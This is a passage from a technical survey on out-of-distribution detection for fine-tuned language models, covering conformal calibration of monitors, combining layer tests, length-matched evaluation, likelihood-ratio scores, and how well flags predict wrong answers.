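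A developer can be more certain of keeping the false-alarm rate below 5% by setting a higher threshold. If the threshold is the second-highest of 99 scores, the chance that the rate exceeds 5% falls to about 4%. The higher threshold lowers the average rate to 2%, but it also makes the monitor miss more OOD queries. Bates and colleagues give a correction that covers every threshold at once. With 1,000 calibration queries, it raises a p-value of 0.025 to 0.038.

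The guarantee does not cover the detection rate. A monitor that gives every query a random score satisfies it, flagging 5% of ID queries and 5% of OOD queries.

The guarantee also fails when users' wording drifts. A hospital might calibrate its monitor on terse exam questions and then receive long, worried messages from patients. If ID scores are normally distributed and this change raises them by one standard deviation, the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 26%. The p-values alone can't show whether the extra flags come from new topics or new wording. The developer can recalibrate on recent messages, but somebody has to confirm that those messages are ID, because OOD queries in the calibration set would raise the threshold.

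### SCOPE: choosing one layer, then calibrating

*SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of calibration on generative models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models were not fine-tuned for the ID task, so a dataset, such as a collection of banking requests, defines what counts as ID.

Their monitor reads the last token's vector before the model generates an answer. For each layer, they train a linear classifier to separate ID queries from a development set of OOD queries. They keep the layer whose classifier has the highest AUROC on held-out development data, then set the threshold using separate ID queries. For a target false-alarm rate ε and M calibration queries, they bound the average false-alarm rate by ε + 1/(M + 1). This bound is slightly looser than the one above and also covers a threshold set at the ordinary 95th percentile.

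On one split of banking requests, the linear classifier had a false-alarm rate of 18% at 95% detection, compared with 83% for the Mahalanobis distance. This comparison favours the classifier, which was trained on OOD examples and used the best layer, while the Mahalanobis distance used no OOD examples and the last layer. In a second experiment, both scores used the same selected layer and a 5% target. "Flagged" is the share of test queries above the threshold.

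| ID data | Test queries | Linear: AUROC | Linear: flagged | Mahalanobis: AUROC | Mahalanobis: flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Translation dataset | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs | 0.75 | 40% | 0.84 | 0% |
| Travel requests | Banking requests | 0.98 | 94% | 0.99 | 92% |
| 38 types of banking request | 39 other types | 0.45 | 4% | 0.70 | 18% |
| 38 types of banking request | Paraphrases of the same types | 0.60 | 13% | 1.00 | 100% |
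| Film reviews | More film reviews | 0.50 | 6% | 0.50 | 5% |

The guarantee held for new film reviews, of which about 5% were flagged (last row). It did not hold for 500 banking requests that another language model had reworded without changing what the customer wanted. The Mahalanobis monitor flagged all of them, and nearest neighbours flagged 73%. These paraphrases may share a style that real customers don't have, so the rates could be lower in practice. The linear classifier flagged only 13%, but it also missed nearly all the new types of request, so it may be insensitive to both rewording and new request types.

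The newsgroup row shows how a monitor can rank queries well and still detect nothing. If every OOD query scored higher than 84% of ID queries and lower than the other 16%, the AUROC would be 0.84, but a threshold set to flag 5% of ID queries would flag no OOD queries.

The linear classifier's AUROC on new types of banking request was 0.96 in the first experiment and 0.45 in the second, and Li and colleagues don't explain the difference. The OOD examples used for training may have been more similar to the test queries in the first experiment. A developer who can't anticipate what users will ask should not count on the higher figure.

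The monitor increased the time to process a query from 9.6 to 9.8 milliseconds, not counting the one-off search for a layer.

### Testing several layers

A monitor that tests three layers at the 5% level and flags a query if any of the tests flags it can have a false-alarm rate of up to 15%. If the tests were independent, the rate would be 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%. SCOPE avoids this increase by choosing one layer before calibration. A developer who wants to use several layers has to combine the tests.

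Scores from different layers can have different ranges, so *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Multitesting-based Layer-wise Feature Fusion* (2024) first converts them to p-values. The simplest way to combine K p-values is the Bonferroni method, which multiplies the smallest by K. Vovk and Wang (2012), in *Combining p-values via averaging*, cover several other rules that work under any dependence among the p-values, including twice their arithmetic mean and e (about 2.72) times their geometric mean.

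The best rule depends on how the evidence is spread across layers. If three layers give p-values of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.6, Bonferroni gives 0.03 and flags the query, while twice the mean is 0.74 and does not. If all three give 0.02, Bonferroni gives 0.06 and accepts the query, while twice the mean is 0.04 and flags it.

*Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) instead adapts the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which compares the sorted p-values with rising limits. For three layers at the 5% level, the limits are 0.0167, 0.0333 and 0.05. The Simes test, a simple test of this kind, flags the query if any p-value is at or below its limit. It would flag the queries in both examples, but its usual justification assumes independent p-values, which layers of one model are unlikely to produce. Dividing the limits by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or about 1.83, makes the test valid under any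 dependence. The test then still flags the second query, whose p-values of 0.02 are all below the highest limit of 0.027, but it accepts the first, because 0.01 is above the lowest limit of 0.009.

### Polysemantic Dropout

Gupta and colleagues combine p-values from three layers in their method, Polysemantic Dropout. For each query, they switch off neurons and count how many the model can lose before its answer changes, rather than measuring where the query's features lie. They expect a specialised model to store knowledge of its own domain more redundantly, so its answers to ID queries should withstand the loss of more neurons.

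The model first answers the query normally. The method then lists the 30 most active neurons in one layer at the last token of the answer, switches off five, and has the model answer again. GPT-4o-mini judges whether the meaning has changed. If it hasn't, the method switches off five more, and so on up to 30. The dropout tolerance is the share of the layer's neurons that must be switched off to change the meaning, and the OOD score is 1 minus that share. The method repeats this at layers 7, 15 and 22, converts each score to a conformal p-value, and takes twice the mean of the three p-values.

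The tests used two models based on Llama 2, EYE-LLaMA and MentaLLaMA, which specialise in eye medicine and mental health respectively. The OOD questions came from COVID-19 research articles and medical entrance exams, with eye questions removed for EYE-LLaMA. The table gives AUROC.

| Score | EYE-LLaMA, COVID-19 | EYE-LLaMA, exams | MentaLLaMA, COVID-19 | MentaLLaMA, exams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
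| Raw score, layer 7 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| p-value, layer 7 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Combined p-value, three layers | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

The difference between the first two rows is puzzling. AUROC depends only on how queries are ranked, and the score and its p-value should rank them in essentially the same order, since the p-value falls as the score rises. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Its largest reported gain, 37%, matches the gap between 0.54 and 0.91, so it depends on this comparison. Combining layers adds less, between 2 and 8 points over the layer-7 p-value.

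The score may also partly reflect question format, because multiple-choice answers changed more easily than free-form ones and the exam questions were all multiple-choice. The paper doesn't compare the method with Mahalanobis distance or any other feature-space monitor, so it can't show whether the extra computation is worthwhile.

The method can't start until the model has answered the query once, and it can then need 18 more answers, each with a call to GPT-4o-mini. The paper gives no running time. About 3% of queries to EYE-LLaMA kept the same answer throughout at all three layers, and the method accepts those by default.

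The false alarm rate stayed below the chosen level for EYE-LLaMA but exceeded it for MentaLLaMA at some of the higher levels tested. One of the paper's alternative rules also lacks the claimed guarantee. It multiplies the harmonic mean of the p-values by ln K, which is 1.10 for three layers, but Vovk and Wang's formula requires a factor of about 2.75 for three p-values.

### Conversations and streams of queries

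Testing repeatedly during a conversation raises the false-alarm rate, just as testing at several layers does. If a monitor tests each of ten turns at the 5% level, it will flag 40% of entirely ID conversations if the tests are independent, and up to 50% otherwise. Testing each turn at 0.5% limits the conversation-level rate to 5%, but requires at least 199 calibration queries, because 99 queries can't give a p-value below 0.01.

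A developer could instead calibrate on whole conversations, scoring each by its highest-scoring turn and setting the threshold to accept 95% of held-out ID conversations. This also accounts for later turns being unlike single questions because they include earlier text.

An operator may also want to know whether the traffic as a whole has changed. SCOPE tests this with an e-process, a running total of evidence that starts at 1. With Li and colleagues' default settings and a false-alarm rate of 5%, each flag multiplies the total by 0.30/0.05 = 6, and each accepted query multiplies it by 0.70/0.95 = 0.74. If the monitor flags 5% of queries, the expected multiplier is

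0.05 × 6 + 0.95 × 0.74 ≈ 1

so the total doesn't grow on average. The probability that it ever reaches 100 is then at most 1%, however long the operator watches. Three flags in a row take it to 216 and raise the alarm. But the total tends to shrink unless the monitor flags more than about 15% of queries, so a rise from 5% to 10% would often go unnoticed.

The 1% limit holds only if this monitor's false-alarm rate is at most 5%, which an average over calibration sets doesn't ensure. If an unlucky calibration set gives a rate of 9%, the limit rises to about 10%. Also, Li and colleagues tested shuffled collections of separate queries, not conversations or live traffic.

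Sharing one calibration set can also make other tests on many queries unreliable. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) illustrates how a calibration set with unusually low scores lowers all the p-values together. This violates the independence assumption of Fisher's method, a standard test that adds up the logarithms of p-values. Bates and colleagues show that with three times as many test queries as calibration queries, a Fisher test at the 5% level raises a false alarm about 20.5% of the time. For a batch of separate queries, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still limits the expected share of flags that are false, again on average over calibration sets.

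## How detectors are tested and compared

A developer can learn from calibration how often a monitor will flag ID queries, but not how often it will catch OOD ones, because that depends on what users ask. To estimate the detection rate, researchers usually treat one public dataset as ID and others as OOD, and measure how well a detector separates them.

Two datasets usually differ in more than subject. A detector that only counted tokens would separate full-length film reviews from short ones almost perfectly, but it would not detect tenancy law questions sent to a medical model if they were as short as the medical ones. Differences in format can make test results misleading in the same way, and may have done so in the Polysemantic Dropout tests, where one OOD set was entirely multiple-choice.

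### Matching texts by length

Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, tested how much of a detector's success comes from text length. Saghir sorted the texts into bins by token count and drew equal numbers of ID and OOD texts from each bin. For example, if the bin for 20 to 25 tokens holds 30 ordinary messages and 8 spam messages, the matched set keeps 8 of each. Saghir then computed the AUROC on the matched set, where ID and OOD texts have similar lengths.

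The table gives the AUROC of three detectors before and after matching. The detectors used features from a pretrained Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters. Ordinary text messages and harmless prompts were ID, and spam and jailbreak prompts (attempts to get around a model's safety training) were OOD.

| Detector | Spam, all texts | Spam, matched | Jailbreaks, all texts | Jailbreaks, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
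| Spread and drift of token vectors | 0.919 | 0.530 | 0.836 | 0.455 |
| Mahalanobis distance, adjusted using similar ID texts | 0.890 | 0.828 | 0.839 | 0.626 |
| Mahalanobis distance on layer-to-layer changes | 0.828 | 0.848 | 0.765 | 0.850 |

On the full spam data, the first of the three detectors ranked highest. When spam and ordinary messages were matched for length, it did little better than chance, and the detector that had ranked lowest came first. Spam messages in the full data were on average 2.3 times as long as ordinary ones, so the first detector had probably been measuring length.

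Matching kept only 30% of the spam data, and the matched results apply only to lengths at which both kinds of message occur. It also leaves other differences in place. For example, the harmless prompts and the jailbreaks came from different collections, and a detector could still use that difference to tell them apart.

An easier check is to use the token count as a score and report its AUROC next to the detector's. If the two are close, the test provides little evidence that the detector responds to subject matter. To control for source, an evaluator can take ID and OOD texts from the same dataset, for example by treating some topics of *HuffPost* headlines as ID and the rest as OOD. To control for style, the evaluator can have one language model reword both sets, so that a detector can't separate them by whether they were reworded.

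### Scores that rank queries backwards

Some of Saghir's detectors ranked texts in the wrong order even after matching. With ordinary tweets as ID and hateful tweets as OOD, a distance score computed from layer-to-layer changes had an AUROC of 0.444 (95% confidence interval 0.405 to 0.492). A simple classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.644 with the same features, so they did contain useful information. But the distance score tended to place hateful tweets closer to the ID data than ordinary tweets were.

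This can happen because a group's average squared distance from the ID centre has two parts:

average squared distance = squared distance of the group's own centre + spread around that centre

The centre of the hateful tweets was further away than that of the ordinary tweets, which raised their average squared distance by 0.38. But the hateful tweets also clustered more tightly, which lowered it by 2.08, so their average was smaller overall. The same effect may also explain why the anatomy questions lay closer to a medical model's training data than new exam questions did.

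Reversing the detector's score would change the result from 0.444 to 0.556. If a researcher reverses it after seeing the test labels, the new result shows only that the two groups can be separated, not that the original detector works. The evaluator should fix the direction of the score, the layer, the number of clusters and every other setting before the test.

These reversals may be uncommon. None of ten other datasets in the same paper showed a clear reversal; five gave results clearly above chance and five were inconclusive. The reversed tasks also involved toxicity or irony rather than an unfamiliar subject, and the models weren't fine-tuned.

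### What AUROC hides when OOD queries are rare

Test sets often contain similar numbers of ID and OOD queries, but a deployed medical model may receive very few OOD ones. If 2% of 10,000 queries are OOD, a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate raises 490 false alarms on the 9,800 ID queries, however many of the 200 OOD queries it catches. The first row below uses the 55% detection rate that LoRA-BAM's boxes achieved on anatomy questions.

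| False-alarm rate | Detection rate | OOD queries caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 55% | 110 | 490 | 18% |
| 5% | 95% | 190 | 490 | 28% |
| 5% | 100% | 200 | 490 | 29% |
| 0.5% | 55% | 110 | 49 | 69% |

In general, if a share π of queries is OOD, the monitor detects a share d of them and its false-alarm rate is f, then the share of correct flags is

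πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

At a 5% false-alarm rate, more than two-thirds of flags are wrong even if the monitor detects every OOD query. Cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold reduces the share of wrong flags far more than improving detection would, provided the monitor still detects 55% of OOD queries at the stricter threshold.

AUROC does not show any of this, because it stays the same whether OOD queries make up 2% of traffic or 50%. It also summarizes performance across every possible threshold, including many that no operator would use.

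Suppose one detector scores half of the OOD queries above every ID query and can't distinguish the other half from ID queries. Its AUROC is 0.75, and at a 5% false-alarm rate it catches 105 of the 200 OOD queries. A second detector scores every OOD query above 75% of ID queries and below the other 25%. Its AUROC is also 0.75, but at the same false-alarm rate it catches no OOD queries, and all 490 of its flags are false alarms.

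An evaluator should report detection at the false-alarm rate the operator can tolerate, which may be well below 5%. Measuring such low rates takes many in-distribution queries. A true rate of 0.5% produces five false alarms per 1,000 queries on average, but a count anywhere from one to ten would be unsurprising.

### Perplexity

Feature-space monitors compete with detectors that use the model's output probabilities, a division that Lang and colleagues also use in their survey. For a classifier, the usual output score is its confidence. For a language model, it is perplexity, which for a text of T tokens is

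PPL(x) = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(x_t | earlier tokens))

where the sum runs over all the tokens. A model that gives every token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20.

Perplexity under a pretrained model mostly measures how unusual a text is in general. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that the perplexity of statements under OLMo, a model with a public training corpus, was closely related to how often their word sequences occurred in that corpus. A plainly worded question about tenancy law should have low perplexity, so a monitor that relies on perplexity would accept it.

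A developer can instead compute perplexity with the fine-tuned model, but the result still depends on both how hard the text is to predict in general and how much it differs from the fine-tuning data. Chen and colleagues tested a small GPT-2 model fine-tuned on the ID texts, averaging over five seeds. Under non-semantic shift, perplexity had an FPR95 of 65.81%, more than twice that of distances on pretrained features. Its FPR95 under semantic shift was 93.42%, barely better than guessing and nearly three times that of distances on fine-tuned features.

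Perplexity may be more useful when combined with a feature score. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* added perplexity and Mahalanobis distance to guard models, which are classifiers trained to recognise unsafe behaviour. This increased the detection rate for misaligned responses by an average of 7 percentage points. Perplexity worked well when many tokens in a response were improbable, as in flattering replies.

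### The ratio of pretrained to fine-tuned probability

Zhang and colleagues compare a text's probability under two models. Their starting point is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics. If ID queries follow a distribution p_in and OOD queries follow p_out, then for any false-alarm rate the rule with the highest detection rate is to flag the queries with the largest ratio

p_out(x) / p_in(x)

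The fine-tuned model provides an estimate of p_in. Nobody knows p_out, so the method assumes that OOD queries are ordinary human language and uses the pretrained model as a stand-in. The OOD score is then

S(x) = p_pretrained(x) / p_fine-tuned(x)

or, after taking logarithms,

log S(x) = Σ [log p_pretrained(x_t | earlier tokens) − log p_fine-tuned(x_t | earlier tokens)]

Fine-tuning makes texts like the training data more probable, so those texts get a low score. A rare word that is equally improbable under the base and fine-tuned models cancels out, so the score, unlike perplexity, doesn't depend on how hard a text is to predict in general.

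The pretraining corpus also contains text like the fine-tuning data, but this needn't change the ranking. If a share a of the corpus follows p_in and the rest follows p_out, the score equals

(1 − a) × p_out(x) / p_in(x) + a

which increases whenever the true ratio does. In practice, both models only approximate these distributions, and "everything else in the corpus" may not resemble what users ask.

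The paper's far-OOD tests used newsgroup posts as ID data and Llama 2 and Mistral models fine-tuned with LoRA, with results averaged over five runs. The ratio from the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 had an AUROC of 1.000 on each of three datasets: short film reviews, sentence pairs from news and Wikipedia, and full-length film reviews. Raw likelihood, the probability from one model alone, had AUROCs of 0.008, 0.063 and 0.755 on the same datasets, in that order.

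Raw likelihood failed because each extra token multiplies a text's likelihood by another number below 1. If the log-probability per token averages −3, a 19-token film review has a log-likelihood of −57 and a 289-token newsgroup post has one of −867. The short OOD text therefore gets a much higher likelihood than the long ID one. Taking the ratio largely removes this effect because both models score the same number of tokens.

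The newsgroup test is poor at separating good methods, since distances on a pretrained RoBERTa had already come close to perfect on it. Its long posts also make detection easier for the ratio, because the log score adds up over tokens. If fine-tuning raises the log-probability of each ID token by 0.2, a 289-token post gets a log score of −57.8, but a 19-token query gets only −3.8. If OOD texts score close to zero, the short query is much harder to distinguish from them.

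Near-OOD results on short requests to an assistant were more mixed. The table gives AUROC for the ratio and for a Mahalanobis detector that used the class labels of the ID requests.

| Dataset | Likelihood ratio, Llama 2 7B | Mahalanobis with class labels |
|---|---|---|
| ROSTD | 0.994 | 0.998 |
| SNIPS | 0.993 | 0.978 |
| CLINC150 | 0.917 | 0.982 |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the labels helped most on CLINC150 because it has 150 in-distribution classes. A developer with unlabeled medical questions can't get this advantage.

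Raw likelihood beat the likelihood ratio in one realistic test, which used text-message spam as the OOD data. With the same Llama 2 model, raw likelihood had an AUROC of 0.960 and the ratio had 0.866. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to deliberate misspellings in the spam, which violate the assumption that OOD texts are ordinary language.

Length could also explain the 0.960. In Saghir's sample from the same collection, spam messages were much longer than ordinary ones, which by itself lowers their total likelihood. After length matching, perplexity under the small Qwen model had an AUROC of only 0.298, so the spam was generally more predictable per token than ordinary messages. Misspelling would make it less predictable. The two tests used different models, so this doesn't establish that length explains the 0.960, but that test should be repeated with length-matched messages.

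### Scoring the question or the answer

A question may be too short to reveal whether it is OOD, so Zhang and colleagues also had the fine-tuned model answer it and computed the ratio on the answer. This relies on fine-tuned models often giving strange answers outside their domain, as MetaMath did when asked about nuclear power plants. The researchers tested the ratio on four inputs: the question alone, the answer alone, the two together, and the answer given the question.

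The table shows AUROC for three specialised seven-billion-parameter models based on Llama 2. The OOD questions came from SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test based on Wikipedia.

| Model | ID questions | Question | Answer | Question and answer | Answer given question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | GSM8K | 0.112 | 0.546 | 0.536 | 0.688 |
| Maths | MATH | 0.214 | 0.638 | 0.653 | 0.739 |
| Law | CaseHOLD | 0.246 | 0.908 | 0.205 | 0.392 |
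| Medicine | PubMedQA | 0.902 | 0.794 | 0.897 | 0.576 |

For the law model, detectors that used only the answer worked well, but those that used only the question ranked queries backwards. The question worked better than the answer for the medical model. Both models were trained with the same method, so the method alone can't explain the difference. The OOD data also mattered. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense, using only the question gave an AUROC above 0.92 for every model.

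The paper describes the answer alone as consistently better than the other versions, with an AUROC always above 0.5, but the results don't fully support this. The answer alone wasn't the best version for the maths or medical models in the table, and a larger maths model had an AUROC of 0.496 on GSM8K. Without OOD examples, a developer can't tell which version to use.

Even the law model's monitor, which scored 0.908, would be hard to use in practice. At the threshold that caught 95% of SQuAD questions, it also flagged 37% of legal ones. (The paper doesn't specify which class its FPR95 counts. It is probably the ID class, because the GSM8K rates are all multiples of 1/1,319 and that test has 1,319 ID questions.) If 2% of 10,000 queries were OOD, the law monitor would raise more than 3,600 false alarms, and only 5% of its flags would be correct.

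The answer score also takes longer because the model must finish its answer first, and both models must then process that answer by itself. A feature-space monitor can reject or reroute a query before the model writes anything.

### What a fair comparison needs

Many published comparisons change several things at once. The near-OOD table above compares a ratio from Llama 2 with a Mahalanobis distance that used class labels, so it can't show which score would perform better on the same model with the same information.

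| Condition | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Same fine-tuned model for every detector | One detector wins because its model has better features |
| Same share of ID queries accepted | The stricter monitor appears to detect more |
| Several training seeds | One unusual training run decides the ranking |
| Confidence intervals | A small test set makes a chance difference look real |
| Near-OOD queries matched to ID in length and format | A detector succeeds without recognising the subject |
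| Paraphrased ID queries | A monitor that flags any new wording looks sensitive |
| Measured latency | A score that needs an answer appears as practical as one that doesn't |

LoRA-BAM's results at equal Δ, where the monitor that detected more also flagged far more ID paraphrases, show why ID acceptance matters.

Confidence intervals matter most after length matching, because matching can leave very little data. In Saghir's held-out jailbreak test, only 18 examples per class remained. The AUROC was 0.657, with an interval of 0.488 to 0.853, so the detector could have been anything from no better than chance to good.

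To compare two detectors, the evaluator should resample the test queries many times and subtract one AUROC from the other within each resample, so that both detectors are scored on the same mix of easy and hard queries. On spam, the AUROC for nearest neighbours was 0.149 higher than for the distance on layer-to-layer changes, with an interval of 0.094 to 0.219. On hate speech, the difference was only 0.042 and the interval included zero.

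### Which detectors win

Saghir also compared output scores with feature scores on one model and the same length-matched texts. The table gives AUROC. Energy is an output score based on the raw values the model assigns to every possible next token before converting them to probabilities. In the last row, world news was ID and sports news was OOD.

| OOD texts | Energy | Perplexity | Nearest neighbours, last layer | Mahalanobis on layer-to-layer changes |
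|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic chat | 0.607 | 0.591 | 0.336 | 0.410 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.775 | 0.760 | 0.684 | 0.847 |
| Hateful tweets | 0.520 | 0.556 | 0.530 | 0.398 |
| Spam | 0.338 | 0.298 | 0.925 | 0.867 |
| Sports news | 0.658 | 0.539 | 0.924 | 0.751 |

No detector performed best on every test. The nearest-neighbour monitor was well ahead on the news test, which is the closest to a medical model receiving questions about another subject. However, its AUROC ranged from 0.573 to 0.921 on five further datasets of topics or types of request. The paper gives no intervals for these results, which come from a small model without fine-tuning.

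Differences between feature-based detectors may shrink as models grow. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) compared the Mahalanobis distance with a more elaborate detector on three sizes of Qwen3. Their detector uses a small diffusion model, a network that learns to remove added noise, trained on the ID feature vectors, to check whether the region around a query's vector looks typical.

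With film-review snippets as ID and texts from other sources as OOD, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.939 on the 0.6-billion-parameter model, and the diffusion detector had 0.764. On the four-billion-parameter model, they had 0.951 and 0.949. On CLINC150, the two were within 0.01 of each other at every size and reached about 0.90 on the largest model. The likelihood ratio had a similar AUROC of 0.917 on a fine-tuned Llama 2, although the papers may have split the dataset differently.

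The diffusion detector delayed the start of the model's answer by about 5.4 milliseconds per query on a consumer graphics card. On the largest model, it was no more accurate than the Mahalanobis distance, which needs no second network.

The CLINC150 results also show how much the set-up can matter. Using the same 0.6-billion-parameter model, Barkley and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.856 for the Mahalanobis distance, while Saghir reports 0.668 for nearest neighbours after matching texts by word count. The difference could come from the matching, the detector, the layer or the number of stored examples, which Saghir capped at 500.

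None of these studies meets all the conditions for a fair test. Saghir controls for length and reports many intervals but doesn't fine-tune the models. Zhang and colleagues use fine-tuned generative models but compare the ratio with feature scores from other models. LoRA-BAM and SCOPE include paraphrased ID queries, but LoRA-BAM compares only feature monitors and SCOPE doesn't fine-tune its models for the ID task.

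The most useful missing experiment would compare box monitors, nearest neighbours, the Mahalanobis distance and the likelihood ratio on the same LoRA model. Computing the ratio on the question alone would allow all four to flag OOD questions before the model answers. For a medical model, the OOD set could contain legal and veterinary questions that match the medical ones in length and style.

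## What a flag says about the answer

Detection rates and AUROCs measure how well a monitor separates ID queries from OOD ones, but an operator usually wants to know whether the model's answer is right. A flag is only indirect evidence of that, because a model can get unfamiliar questions right and familiar ones wrong.

### Familiar errors and unfamiliar successes

Suppose a medical model receives 10,000 queries, 2% of which are OOD. It answers 90% of the ID queries and 60% of the OOD queries correctly. The table shows the results for a perfect monitor, which flags every OOD query and nothing else.

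| Query | Answer | Number | Monitor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | Right | 8,820 | Accepts | Correct answer delivered |
| ID | Wrong | 980 | Accepts | Missed error |
| OOD | Right | 120 | Flags | Needless flag |
| OOD | Wrong | 80 | Flags | Caught error |

This monitor flags 80 of the 1,060 wrong answers, or 7.5%. Among the queries it accepts, 10.0% of the answers are wrong, compared with 10.6% without a monitor. A more realistic monitor, with a false-alarm rate of 5% and a detection rate of 55%, would flag 600 queries. If its flags within each group don't depend on whether the answer is right, 93 of those 600 answers (15.5%) would be wrong, compared with 10.3% of the accepted ones.

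Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that researchers should judge monitors by the errors they catch. They used the known ID and OOD labels to simulate a perfect OOD detector for image classifiers in 54 combinations of network and dataset. In 18 of these, the OOD images showed classes absent from training. The detector still caught a median of less than 93% of the errors. All the errors it missed were on ID images, so it would miss a larger share if OOD images were rarer.

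Every flag in those 18 tests marked an error, because a classifier can't predict a class it has never learned. A language model can answer a question about tenancy law if its pretraining covered the subject, so flags on new topics can be needless. Flags on altered images can be needless too. In one example, doubling the brightness lowered a classifier's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%. A monitor that flagged all the brightened images would reject about four correct predictions for every wrong one.

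A developer who chooses a monitor by its OOD results may also choose the wrong one. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors, and the results depended on whether they counted the OOD images caught or the classifier errors caught. The box monitor by Henzinger and colleagues caught the most errors but not the most OOD images. A simple version without clustering caught 75% of errors on average, and 68% of the images it flagged were misclassified. Building the boxes only from correctly classified training images raised the share of errors caught to 77% with almost no loss of precision.

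Distance in feature space doesn't always track unfamiliarity. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, close to chance, because features that separate cats from vehicles may not separate cats from dogs. The problem may be milder for pretrained language models, which start with much richer features.

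### Whether anatomy is outside a medical model's competence

The main difference between near-OOD medical questions and the ID ones may be that they come from different question banks. Salimbeni and colleagues included the MMLU subjects "college medicine", "professional medicine" and "medical genetics" in their near-OOD group. So a flag on such a question doesn't necessarily mean that the question is outside the model's knowledge.

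A developer can check whether flags on anatomy questions are needless by having the model answer a few hundred of them and comparing its accuracy with its accuracy on held-out exam questions. If the two are similar, the anatomy questions belong in the monitor's ID data. If accuracy on anatomy is much lower, flagging these questions is useful whatever their label. Neither Salimbeni and colleagues nor the LoRA-BAM paper reports this comparison, so we can't tell from their detection rates on anatomy how many flags were needless.

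### Distance as a predictor of wrong answers

Salimbeni and colleagues did test whether their scores predict errors. They compared the Mahalanobis distance with the entropy of the model's answer,

H = −Σ fᵢ log fᵢ

where fᵢ is the probability the model gives to option i. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of one option and highest when it gives all four the same probability. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing wrong answers from right ones.

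| Score | Medical exam (ID) | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.554 | 0.541 | 0.547 |
| Distance, last layer | 0.528 | 0.509 | 0.510 |
| Distance, LoRA features | 0.531 | 0.523 | 0.509 |
| LoRA distance and entropy | 0.589 | 0.576 | 0.543 |

All of these values are close to 0.5. The LoRA distance separated law questions from medical ones almost perfectly, but within the far-OOD group it barely distinguished wrong answers from right ones. The paper gives no confidence intervals. With 1,000 questions, half of them answered wrongly, the 95% margin around a chance result would be about ±0.036, so 0.523 would be consistent with guessing.

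The test compares right and wrong answers within each group of questions. Distance would predict errors better in mixed traffic if the model made more mistakes on law than on medicine, but an operator still couldn't use such a score to decide which of two law answers to trust.

Combining distance with entropy raised the near-OOD AUROC from 0.541 to 0.576 but slightly lowered the far-OOD AUROC. To put the two on a similar scale, the researchers converted the squared distance to a p-value and added it to the entropy. The p-value falls as the distance grows, so the formula as printed would give an unfamiliar question a lower score. They may have used 1 − p in the experiment. With about 1,000 features, the p-value is also nearly a yes-or-no measure, falling from above 0.99 at a squared distance of 900 to below 0.001 at 1,200.

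### Missing knowledge and ambiguous questions

Salimbeni and colleagues combined the two scores because a model can be uncertain for different reasons. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. A question about the notice period in a local housing by-law has a definite answer, which a model could learn from more data. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity in the data. If a user asks only "Why does my head hurt?", a model with perfect medical knowledge still couldn't name the cause.

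The researchers used distance as a measure of missing knowledge and entropy as a measure of ambiguity, but neither measure is exact. Entropy also rises when a model doesn't know the answer and spreads its probability over the options, and it stays low when the model is confidently wrong. Distance can miss gaps in the model's knowledge within the domain, since a question about a rare drug interaction may have the same wording and features as one about a common interaction.

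If the question is ambiguous, the system can ask the user for more detail, but if the model lacks the knowledge to answer, the system needs another source.

### Scores trained on right and wrong answers

A developer who has questions with known answers can train a model to predict errors directly. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that distance-based scores had performed poorly on generated text. Its method still uses the Mahalanobis distances from each layer, but as inputs to a model trained to predict uncertainty.

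*DRIFT* (2026) trained a detector of factual errors on the internal states of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. On datasets other than its training set, most AUROCs were between 0.72 and 0.88 with the question alone, and between 0.75 and 0.93 with the question and answer. These results aren't directly comparable with the medical test because the tasks differ, but they suggest that a model's activations contain more information about errors than the plain distance measures.

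A monitor can predict whether an answer is correct partly by detecting which questions are hard. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026), a probe read the last token of a programming problem, before Qwen3-Coder-30B had written any code, and predicted whether the program would be correct with an AUROC of 0.891. Its AUROC fell to 0.514, near chance, when it had to distinguish correct from incorrect programs for the same problem. Moving to other programming languages lowered the overall AUROC to 0.755. The trained methods' lead over the model's own confidence shrank to about 0.05 for Qwen3-Coder-30B and disappeared for gpt-oss-20b.

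For an operator, the most useful results are the error rates on accepted and rejected queries. *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (2026) measured the first of these for a model that turns questions into database queries and answers 45% of the questions correctly. The study combined several signals of correctness into one score, chose thresholds on half of the questions and tested them on the other half. With one threshold, the system answered 27% of questions and got 24% of those wrong. With a looser threshold, it answered 58% and got 38% of those wrong. If overall accuracy was also 45% in the test half, about two-thirds of the answers rejected at the stricter threshold were wrong.

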